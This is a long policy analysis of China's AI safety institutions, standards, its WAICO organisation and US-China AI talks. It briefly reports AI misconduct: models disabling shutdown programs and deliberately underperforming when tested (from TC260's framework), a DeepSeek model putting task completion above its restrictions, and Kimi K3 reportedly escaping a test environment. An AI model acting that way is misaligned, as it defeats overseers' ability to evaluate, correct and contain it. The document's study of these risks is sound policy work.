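Both reports covered models that were already available, so neither could influence the decision to release them. A red-zone result would have warned the model's developer, but Shanghai AI Lab has no power to order a company to stop. The lab's main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry, so it is less independent of developers than a separate institute could be.

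Beijing-AISI published a set of frontier-risk tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A private company, Fangcun AI, later assessed version 4.1 of DeepSeek's model. It found large improvements in safety, but also cases where the model prioritised finishing a task over following its restrictions, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Fangcun's chief executive argued that independent testing was important before companies deploy AI.

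### Company promises

CAICT has also persuaded companies to make safety commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed promises drafted by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which CAICT leads. AI Frontiers notes that these closely resemble the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit.

There is little sign that anyone checks whether the companies keep these promises. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance was also uneven elsewhere. DeepSeek was missing from the Chinese commitments when CnAISDA reissued them in 2025, and is not known to have faced any penalty.

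Z.ai, the Chinese signatory at Seoul, has gone further in public by working with Concordia AI on the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Testing before release is especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because a developer cannot recall the copies if a serious fault appears later.

A national institute modelled on the British one would give companies an official place to send unreleased models, and the government could see which companies used it, though the institute could not make them keep their promises.

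### New standards in 2026

TC260 dropped the long-term risks from its 2024 draft, but its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers models that take control of computer systems without permission, deceive the people testing them, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It describes reported cases of models that disabled the program meant to shut them down, or deliberately performed worse on tests when they noticed they were being tested. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. The preface also raises the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can foresee or control.

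TC260 released the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes, companies and the CAC's technical centre helped to write it under the CAC's guidance. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* counts 26 contributing organisations. The Chinese government evidently does not need a national institute to bring experts together to write a document.

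The framework defines risk more broadly than the British institute does. OhmyNews points out that the framework includes threats to China's ideological security and treats foreign export controls as a risk to the AI supply chain. It also has five risk levels and an annex on AI agents. Under the annex, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve its most dangerous actions.

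The law does not require companies to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a yardstick that regulators could use when supervising companies. Chinese regulators have other ways to put pressure on a company, so voluntary guidance may influence companies more than it would in Britain.

The planned national standard for AI agents will be binding. In July 2026, Xinhua carried a report that the national standards authority had approved work under the CAC on "Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications". The lead drafters are China Mobile (a state-owned telecoms company), an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre. The standard will cover agents offered to the public, and regulators are to use it for supervision, testing and decisions on market access. It could therefore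 become a second kind of check before release, covering agents' actions as well as chatbots' words. A separate standard from June 2026 covers how agents identify themselves and connect (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*).

The industry ministry, MIIT, is building its own test. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that a research centre under the ministry was looking for companies and experts to help. The centre argued that existing frameworks were inadequate for safety governance and that industry needed a standard testing platform. Its benchmark will combine automated attacks on models with human checks and cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260's 2024 document has the same number of risks and categories, so the centre may be working from the same list.

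The benchmark will measure content safety, values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. None of these six areas is explicitly about weapons or loss of control. CAICT was already testing models for the ministry on some of the same things, so the benchmark adds to the overlap between Chinese bodies.

### What remains undone without one institute

The existing bodies cover standards well, leaving no obvious gap for a new institute to fill. China has the framework, the agent standard, and a regulator that can make companies take both seriously.

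Foreign governments still have no single contact in China with authority over testing. CnAISDA can make introductions, but the CAC has the real power over releases, and Elmgren and Guest considered it a poor partner because of its central role in censorship.

Expertise is also scattered across CAICT, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and Beijing-AISI, which each have their own tests, and MIIT's research centre will soon have another. Some competition is useful because different methods can catch different faults. But testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, requires AI researchers, biologists and people with access to secret information about threats. Shanghai AI Lab's uncertain result on biological and chemical risks shows that a single laboratory can struggle with this work. The government could bring these experts together in an institute, but it could also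 do so through a joint project.

The most serious gap is in independent testing for severe risks before release. The CAC assesses models before public release, but its known tests focus on content, while Shanghai AI Lab tests released models for severe risks. Officials may be secretly testing unreleased models for dangerous abilities, and the security services would have good reason to do so, but no regular arrangement of this kind is publicly known.

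In August 2026, researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got out of a closed test environment at the British AI Security Institute, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The public learned about a Chinese model's dangerous behaviour from a foreign institute. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

The claim that China does not need an institute is therefore too strong, but Chinese leaders may believe it. Wang and MIIT's research centre both acknowledged that existing tests were inadequate. Wang wanted more regular professional testing and the centre wanted a new benchmark, but neither is reported to have proposed a national institute. Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped write Framework 3.0, told CCTV News that the evaluation system would combine companies' own assessments, third-party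 checks and spot checks by regulators. An official who thinks this way would see the gaps as work for existing bodies.

Existing bodies explain the lack of a designated institute better in 2026 than they did in 2024. Back then, Chinese bodies were doing little public testing for severe risks, and supporters of an institute could say that nobody else would do it. By 2026, if the government wanted such tests, it could ask Shanghai AI Lab to run them earlier and the CAC to act on the results.

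### Would an institute slow development?

People who argue that Chinese leaders put growth first often cite the generative AI rules of 2023. The CAC's first draft, in April, would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. It would also have given them three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version, which the CAC issued in July with six other agencies, required only "effective measures" to improve the data and dropped the three-month deadline. It also exempted models that companies develop or use without offering them to the public. The NDRC, MOST and MIIT, which all have an interest in a successful AI industry, signed the final version.

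But the government also held up the industry while it worked on these rules. Outlook India, drawing on Reuters, reports that Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 and released several major products only after the rules took effect in August. The leadership evidently accepted the delay for the sake of political control, even though China was trying to catch up with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

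Since then, the government has promoted the use of AI in the rest of the economy through its "AI plus" programme. Under this programme, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports a target of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027. The guidelines also list 19 uses for agents, from scientific research to public services, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*.

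Even China's main AI safety framework, published by TC260, puts development first. It calls for equal weight on development and safety, but the same sentence makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". In PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman speaking the day after the framework's release mentioned only the equal weight. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that safety at the frontier comes second to growth, and the framework's wording suggests that this is still right.

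But the same government has been tightening its controls. After the Politburo called for risk monitoring in April 2025, the agencies produced the rules on human-like services, the agent guidelines and the plan for a binding standard. The agent guidelines require developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents, and let users keep the final decision. City News Service reports that high-risk fields such as healthcare will also face compulsory standards, government registration and product recalls. The same document contains the adoption target and these controls, so the government apparently thinks safer agents will spread more easily.

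This tightening counts against the idea that Chinese leaders avoid an institute because it would slow development. A binding standard that affects market access burdens companies more than an institute that tests models and writes advice. If leaders were mainly worried about delays, they would have objected to the standard first. The American government also wants rapid growth, and it has kept its institute.

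A more plausible version of the argument is that Chinese leaders could accept rules for agents and still not want a body that might find reasons to hold back a model. Most of the new Chinese rules apply to products people use and leave companies free to train ever more powerful models, whereas an institute like the British one would examine the models themselves. Holding a model back would be especially inconvenient for Chinese companies that rely on releasing open-weight models quickly. This explanation remains a guess, because no Chinese official is known to have given it and the CAC already has the power to delay a model.

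State security minister Chen Yixin's call in September 2026 for a comprehensive system to control AI risks is also fairly weak evidence that China wants a safety institute. China Daily reports that he was worried about hostile forces using AI to spread rumours, which he called a direct threat to "political, institutional and ideological security". He also named American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, as a danger to China's critical infrastructure. Those concerns call for censors, network defences and intelligence on foreign models, and China already has bodies for all three. An institute that tests Chinese models and shares methods with foreign governments would be less useful for addressing them.

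The low priority leaders give severe risks therefore explains the missing institute better than fear of delay does. They can treat these risks as one concern among many and let existing agencies respond as problems appear, as they did with agents. In two weeks of April 2026, a Chinese government database recorded 111 security flaws linked to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and the new guidelines followed on 8 May. Officials had probably started drafting them earlier, but the flaws gave them a visible problem to solve. An institute is easier to postpone because the case for it rests more on risks that have not yet caused serious harm in China.

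## China's case for UN-centred governance and its new organization in Shanghai

Chinese officials have argued since 2023 that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The institutes' network is outside the UN and has only ten members, so a government that holds this view might see little reason to create an institute and join the network. But WAICO, the AI cooperation organization that China founded in Shanghai in July 2026, is also outside the UN. China is therefore willing to work outside the UN despite its officials' stated preference, and that preference may have little to do with its lack of a national institute.

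### What Chinese officials have asked for

Xi Jinping set out China's position in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative. Its main demand is that every country, whatever its size, strength or political system, should have the same right to develop and use AI, and that no group of countries should form an exclusive bloc to hold others back. The Initiative supports talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. It also proposes testing and assessing AI systems according to their level of risk, which countries could do at home without waiting for the UN.

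China still treats the Initiative as the basic statement of its position. *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), which the government sent to a UN commission on science and technology that November, reproduces the text.

In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on "capacity-building", the UN's term for helping poorer countries get the skills, equipment and institutions they need. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and the United States supported it. Four months earlier, China had supported an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Neither resolution was binding, but they show that the two governments could still agree on AI resolutions at the UN in the year the network met without China.

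Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan supports the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI, and calls for countries to build systems for testing and evaluating risks. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organization at the same event, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

Officials have repeated the argument since then. In June 2026, Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the NDRC, the economic planning commission, said China supported the UN as the "main channel" of AI governance. China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026) reports that he also rejected "closed and exclusive development models" and technological monopolies.

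Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the first time he had done so in person. The fullest account of his speech in English is *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, a Global Times article by Ma and Zhang (2026). Xi asked countries to recognise the UN's important role and to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. He wanted AI to remain under human control at all times. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a longstanding Chinese complaint about American restrictions on technology.

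His specific promises were about development. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. It will work with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to set up centres for applying AI. It will also give 30 countries access to a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather. None of the promises that Ma and Zhang report concerns testing models for severe risks.

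In September, reporters asked the foreign ministry about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and called for "true multilateralism". According to PTI, he said China wanted the UN to play the main role.

In the English version of his remarks in July, Xi called the UN's role "important", which is slightly weaker than the "main" role his officials gave it before and after. The day before he spoke, 29 countries had signed the agreement to create an organization outside the UN. That may be why he chose the milder word, but the difference could also be an accident of translation.

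### The interests behind the position

China says it favours UN-centred governance because developing countries deserve an equal voice and exclusive blocs are unfair. Many developing countries agree, and the position also serves Chinese interests.

One reason for China to favour the UN is that developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one. China can expect more support there than in a small group that the United States and Britain set up. Magliveras, a professor of international law, describes the larger aim as becoming the world's "norms-setter" for AI (2026), which would bring China influence even where it did not have the best technology.

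Export controls give China another reason to argue for UN-centred governance. AP noted in its report on Xi's speech that American-led restrictions had kept China from some of the world's most advanced technology. If governments accepted that AI development must be open and non-discriminatory, the United States would find it harder to defend its controls on chips.

At a UN meeting on AI in early July 2026, Chinese representatives also presented the country's cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. The American side argued that heavy regulation would prevent breakthroughs. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which relays Reuters' reporting, quotes an Asian diplomat as saying that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind". A country that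 trains its engineers on Chinese courses and builds its public services on Chinese models may well adopt Chinese standards later.

Sam Daws, an adviser to an AI governance programme at Oxford University, views the same facts more favourably. He told the Global Times that Chinese technology could lower costs for developing countries and help create standards that let machines from different countries work together. The Global Times is a state newspaper, but the benefits he describes would still matter to a government that cannot afford American models.

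China may also favour the UN because the UN can't do much. Magliveras argues that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot lead to binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. A government that did not want foreigners examining its models could support such a process without giving anything up. There is no direct evidence that Chinese leaders think this way, though, and the same suspicion could apply to every other supporter of the UN process.

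### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create two AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It settled how they would work in Resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a late draft of that resolution, limits both bodies to non-military AI.

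The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two should share a nationality. The panel's job is to review existing research and report on it every year, without telling governments what to do. In the summary of its preliminary report, which came out in July 2026, the panel promises an assessment of the evidence that leans towards neither optimism nor pessimism.

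The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, with China voting for the list and the United States against it. Two of the members are Chinese: Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, and Song Haitao, who runs an AI research institute in Shanghai. The limit on members of any one nationality allows China as many members as the United States, a better position than it could have hoped for in the institutes' network in 2024.

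The Global Dialogue is a meeting, open to all UN members, where governments, companies and researchers discuss AI policy. At its first session, in July 2026, China and the United States set out the rival positions that Reuters reported.

Daws credits China with a "leading role" at the UN on AI more generally. China and Zambia set up a group of countries in New York that promotes capacity-building. Daws suggests that Chinese universities and think tanks could use this group to train diplomats from small missions.

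Neither UN body does the work of a safety institute. The panel reviews other people's results, and the Dialogue is for discussion. If anything, the panel increases the need for national testing, because somebody has to produce the evidence it reviews. A Chinese institute could have supplied useful evidence, and China could have presented the institute as a contribution to the UN.

### WAICO and its members

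The agreement on WAICO was signed on 16 July 2026, just under a year after Li proposed the organization. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai. It is not a UN agency, though the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

China is one of the 29 original signatories, though AP's wording, that the countries signed "with China", could suggest there were 29 others. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards policy, lists 29 original signatories, including China. The Russian news agency Tatar-inform gives the same total, counting Russia, China and 27 other states.

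Of the 29, 13 are in Asia (counting Russia, as SESEC's list does), ten in Africa, four in Latin America and two, Belarus and Serbia, in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. Eight more states, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai (2026), a Shanghai business news outlet.

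No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the first 29, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out. China says it would welcome them. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, citing the *South China Morning Post*. The United States seems very unlikely to join. George Chen, a consultant who attended Xi's speech, told AP that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains and includes Japan, Britain, Australia and India.

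The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature did so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first. The Russian site Klerk.ru reports that Russia's government has since accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran's representatives have already attended the organization's first summit, in Beijing, but no other outlet is known to have confirmed that meeting.

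Formally, China does not control WAICO, since it would have one vote and no veto. The members make decisions in a Council, by consensus if they can. Otherwise, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 signatories joined, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only those 26 voted, 18 votes would carry a decision.

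In practice, China will have much more influence than that. It proposed the organization, will host it and keeps the official copy of the treaty. Magliveras describes WAICO as a project "devised and so far executed by one state". He warns that if few states follow the first three, WAICO could operate almost as a bilateral arrangement, since two members would be enough for a meeting.

### Does the agreement cover safety testing?

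Testing AI models is not among WAICO's listed functions. Magliveras went through the agreement article by article, and the nearest thing he found among its purposes is a commitment to address AI risks together and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". It covers only civilian AI. The functions that follow are more practical:

- matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it
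- helping members build up their own AI capacity
- aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards
- joint scientific work, including on open-source AI
- promoting global governance that converges with the UN's work
- cooperation with other international organizations.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a separate summary from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists common standards, compatible systems and open source as the organization's main functions. It does not mention testing.

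If WAICO takes up model testing, it will most likely do so through its function on technical standards. Members could use that function to agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, so it could probably create one for testing without a new treaty. WAICO can also take money from companies with the Council's approval, so a testing group would need strict rules on donations if it were to examine the donors' models.

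Chinese officials have set three priorities for the organization's first years, according to Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026): capacity-building, practical cooperation between members on technology and industry, and support for the UN. The report also includes an assurance that joining will not put unnecessary limits on governments' AI development. That assurance would be awkward if the organization planned to look for faults in its members' models. At the Beijing meeting, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said some members liked the idea.

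| Body | Who belongs | Main work | Does it test models? | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institutes' network | Nine countries and the EU | Common methods for testing and measuring AI | Yes, in joint exercises | Not a member |
| UN scientific panel | 40 individual experts | Yearly review of research on AI | No | Two Chinese experts |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion of AI policy | No | Takes part |
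| WAICO | 38 signatories by November 2026 | Capacity-building, standards and industrial cooperation | Not among its listed functions | Founder and host |

WAICO therefore does not replace a national safety institute or the institutes' network. A Chinese developer could not currently go to it for an outside opinion on whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Can a preference for the UN explain the missing institute?

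This explanation is worth considering because Xi, the planning commission and the foreign ministry have all consistently called for a system in which every state has a voice, and have done so for three years. A new Chinese institute would most naturally have looked to the network for partners. An official who believed in the Chinese position might reasonably have asked why the state should create a body whose closest foreign partners belonged to a group with only ten members.

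But the official statements are about where governments should agree on rules, and they leave open who should test models inside China. Both the Global AI Governance Initiative and the Action Plan call for testing, and neither reserves it for the UN. Membership in the institutes' network also need not conflict much with support for the UN or WAICO. Kenya belongs to both the UN and the network, and was one of the first countries to sign the WAICO agreement.

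Kenya is arguably a poor comparison because, unlike China, it does not claim to lead the countries that the network left out. If an official Chinese institute joined a selective group, other developing countries could ask why China had accepted a privilege that it used to criticise. This is a good reason for staying out of the network but a much weaker one for having no institute, because China could have created one without joining. Such an institute could have tested Chinese models, advised the regulators and sent its results to the UN panel.

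The founders of CnAISDA also saw no conflict between the UN and the institutes, and endorsed both. They wanted a Chinese counterpart to the foreign institutes, so they had reason to say that it would fit official policy, and their view doesn't bind the government. Still, the official who reportedly confirmed government backing for CnAISDA came from the NDRC, whose deputy head called the UN the "main channel" in June 2026. If that report is right, the NDRC was comfortable with both CnAISDA and the UN's role.

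WAICO is a stronger objection to the explanation, because China founded it even though it is outside the UN. Defenders of the explanation would say that WAICO differs from the network because any state can apply to join and its members have promised to work towards convergence with the UN process. The network still has only its ten founding members. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended WAICO's signing and called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

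On this reading, China objects to closed clubs, not to everything outside the UN. That fits its stated reasons better than a literal preference for the UN does, but it doesn't fit all of its behaviour, because China also works on AI through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which are groups of selected states. Daws, who is sympathetic to China's efforts, classes both groups and WAICO as "minilateral" initiatives.

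A simpler description is that China prefers to invest in forums where the United States and its allies do not outnumber it. The UN, BRICS and WAICO meet that condition, but the network of AI safety institutes does not. China attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits despite being outnumbered, so the preference can only be about where it puts its effort. The preference also has more to do with who runs a forum than with the UN itself. This makes the explanation similar to two others, that China fears refusal and that it is reluctant to follow a Western lead, and the same evidence would support all three.

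WAICO is also evidence of how the Chinese leadership behaves when it wants an institution. The legislature ratified the agreement less than four months after the foreign minister signed it, and the choice of host city did not delay it for long. SESEC notes that Shanghai has WAICO and Beijing has the World Data Organization, another new international body, so both cities that had competed over a safety institute in 2024 got an institution.

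The comparison is imperfect because WAICO took no powers away from any Chinese ministry, whereas a national institute might have. It may also be easier to get 28 foreign governments to sign a general agreement than to get the internet regulator and the industry ministry to agree on who tests models. But the leadership was not too busy to think about new AI institutions in 2025 and 2026, since it chose to create one that spreads AI and Chinese influence.

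China's preference for the UN probably made an institute less attractive. A country needed an official institute to join the network of AI safety institutes, but Chinese leaders could do without the network because they had the UN and later WAICO. It is hard to tell from the timing how much this mattered, because China has supported the UN's leading role since 2023 and has had no designated institute throughout that time.

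The UN is unlikely to take over the testing. Daws thinks political support for an international agency to evaluate frontier models before release is "limited", and a body to monitor risks after release has better prospects. He also thinks China could attend the network's meetings and start separate talks on AI safety with Britain and the EU. CnAISDA or one of the laboratories could represent China at such meetings, but only if the other participants did not insist on an official institute.

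## Who speaks for China in talks with the United States

China has talked directly to the United States about AI since 2024, in addition to working through the UN and WAICO. Diplomats and trade negotiators have led the Chinese side so far, and the two governments have agreed on little that would need specialists. If the lack of a national institute matters, it should cause problems when the two governments discuss technical subjects, such as how to test a model before release or which incidents to report to each other.

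### Geneva, May 2024

The first official meeting took place in Geneva in mid-May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, according to Asia Society's June 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American delegation. The United States had a safety institute by then but still sent generalists to lead the talks.

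The Geneva talks produced no known agreement of their own. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, at the military AI summit in Seoul, China had refused to sign a text containing much the same principle, perhaps because of other parts of the text, or because its leaders preferred to make the promise directly to the American president. Four days after the Lima meeting, the institutes' network met for the first time, without China. The United States was therefore willing to deal with China on AI at the highest level while keeping it out of the network.

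The Geneva channel ended when the US administration changed. Asia Society mainly blames the channel's staffing, saying the people in charge had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. A new president might have dropped his predecessor's project regardless of who staffed it, but the argument has some merit because the State Department envoy's position disappeared, while the American institute survived under a new name. A link between two institutes might therefore have lasted longer, although the American one was soon told to look for dangers in Chinese AI.

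### Trade negotiators take over in 2026

The two governments discussed AI again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, the Chinese foreign ministry said Trump and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol", partly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Asia Society noted that China had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States had issued no matching statement.

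The first round took place on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent and the trade official Jamieson Greer took part for the United States. According to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), the United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

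During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed on that term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

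He Lifeng, a Politburo member, is far more senior than the diplomats who went to Geneva, but he oversees finance, commerce and trade with the United States. Asia Society lists other leaders for the areas that matter most to AI safety: Ding Xuexiang for science and technology, Zhang Guoqing for industry, and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits on the Party commission above the CAC. He Lifeng could bargain over tariffs, but he would presumably need these colleagues' agreement before promising anything about how China tests its models.

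### The round due in November

In October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which described what the next round might cover. It cited people connected with the Chinese negotiating team, who said that there had been very little time in September and that the two sides planned to make progress on specific problems in November.

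The first issue was how to define and grade risks, including when a model's behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. Another was the incident channel, for which the two governments would have to settle which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one of them failed to report. The account also called for other countries to have more of a voice, which fits China's usual position.

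Bessent described similar plans in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told reporters the same day that there had been conversations "at a technical level" and that he had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

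Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both thought at least minimal safety measures were a good thing but had not discussed definitions, as iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported. Bessent then told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. In the official Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi asked more generally for AI to remain "under human control".

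The governments apparently planned to hold the next round of the dialogue on 27 November. The only known source for that date is a 21 November report in Taiwan's United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), which said officials were still discussing the agenda and who would attend. On 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin published Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which still described the round as due that month and proposed developers' duties before release as the next topic. As of late November 2026, it was not publicly known whether the meeting had taken place or who had represented either side.

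### Expertise in one place, authority in another

Asia Society argues that neither country has a body that combines technical testing, authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy, diplomacy and access to top leaders, all of which a serious dialogue would need. It calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people who can decide what happens to them. Leaders can open a channel without closing this gap, but Asia Society doubts that they can keep talks going.

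The American institute, which was still called CAISI when the analysis appeared, has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. These agreements are voluntary, though, and the institute's political position is weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the institute to pause publishing its test results.

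Other American agencies have more authority or different expertise. The National Security Agency, which does electronic spying, wants a major say in assessing models. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment to see whether they could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. An executive order of June 2026 began to bring some of this work together. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release, mainly to test for cyber capabilities, but developers can refuse.

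The Chinese system has a similar gap. The foreign ministry has too little rank, money and technical skill to direct the other agencies, and it relies heavily on outside experts such as those at Tsinghua. The commerce ministry has more leverage through export controls, but the NDRC can overrule it in sensitive cases. The security ministries have people who understand cyberattacks, although they seldom meet foreigners. Chinese testing bodies do not seem to have CAISI's close contact with developers, or arrangements with the police and security services for testing models in secret.

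An institute like the American one would not close this gap, which the United States still has despite having an institute. It could offer the more modest benefit of giving China a recognised technical counterpart.

### What each body could promise

The table compares the American institute, now called CAISI, with the Chinese organisations that might be its counterparts in talks. What they could offer is inferred from their known powers and work, not from offers anyone has made.

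| Body | What it could offer | What it could not promise |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Test methods and results for public models | A delay to a release, or access to companies' unreleased models |
| CnAISDA | Meetings with experts from its eight members | Its own tests, or cooperation by Chinese companies |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Comparison of tests for severe risks | Action by a regulator |
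| CAICT | Test methods and links to the industry ministry and AI companies | Anything that binds the CAC |
| TC260 | Common definitions of risks and risk levels | Test results |
| CAC | Stricter checks before release, or pressure on a company to fix a model | Expert judgement on severe risks without outside help |
| Foreign ministry | Agreement on principles | Action by the CAC, the NDRC or the security services |
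| Commerce ministry | Concessions on trade and export controls | Rules or tests for AI models |

China and the United States could already discuss testing methods without creating a new institution, because Shanghai AI Lab and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models for severe risks. If China named the lab its national institute, the lab would gain an official title and presumably more contact with ministries, but it would still depend on the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to influence a model's release.

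An incident would be harder to handle. CAISI might, for example, discover that a Chinese open-weight model could break out of a closed test environment, as Kimi K3 reportedly did in Britain in August 2026. If the warning went through the trade channel, the commerce ministry would receive it first. Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT could repeat the test, and the CAC could put pressure on the developer. But these organisations answer to different superiors, and while they conferred, people would keep downloading the model. A warning about an American model could also fail to reach someone who understood it.

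A central institute could shorten this path, but so could an office with a duty officer and a contact list. China's national computer emergency response centre already works with the CAC on AI risks and might be a more natural choice. The need for an incident channel is therefore a weak argument for an institute. A stronger argument is the need to decide beforehand what counts as a serious incident, which requires people who can compare test results and keep working on the subject between meetings.

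### Would a designated institute have made a difference?

People who think a designated Chinese institute would help the talks can point to the November agenda, which includes grading risks and comparing tests before release, the kind of work that institutes do. Asia Society says that talks need "counterpart capacity" on both sides, because otherwise one government may discuss cyber defence while the other asks for access to models. It also points out that official technical counterparts could be harder to name when one side has an agency and the other has a network. A Chinese institute with permanent staff could keep records, learn which American tests were reliable and continue working after a summit went badly.

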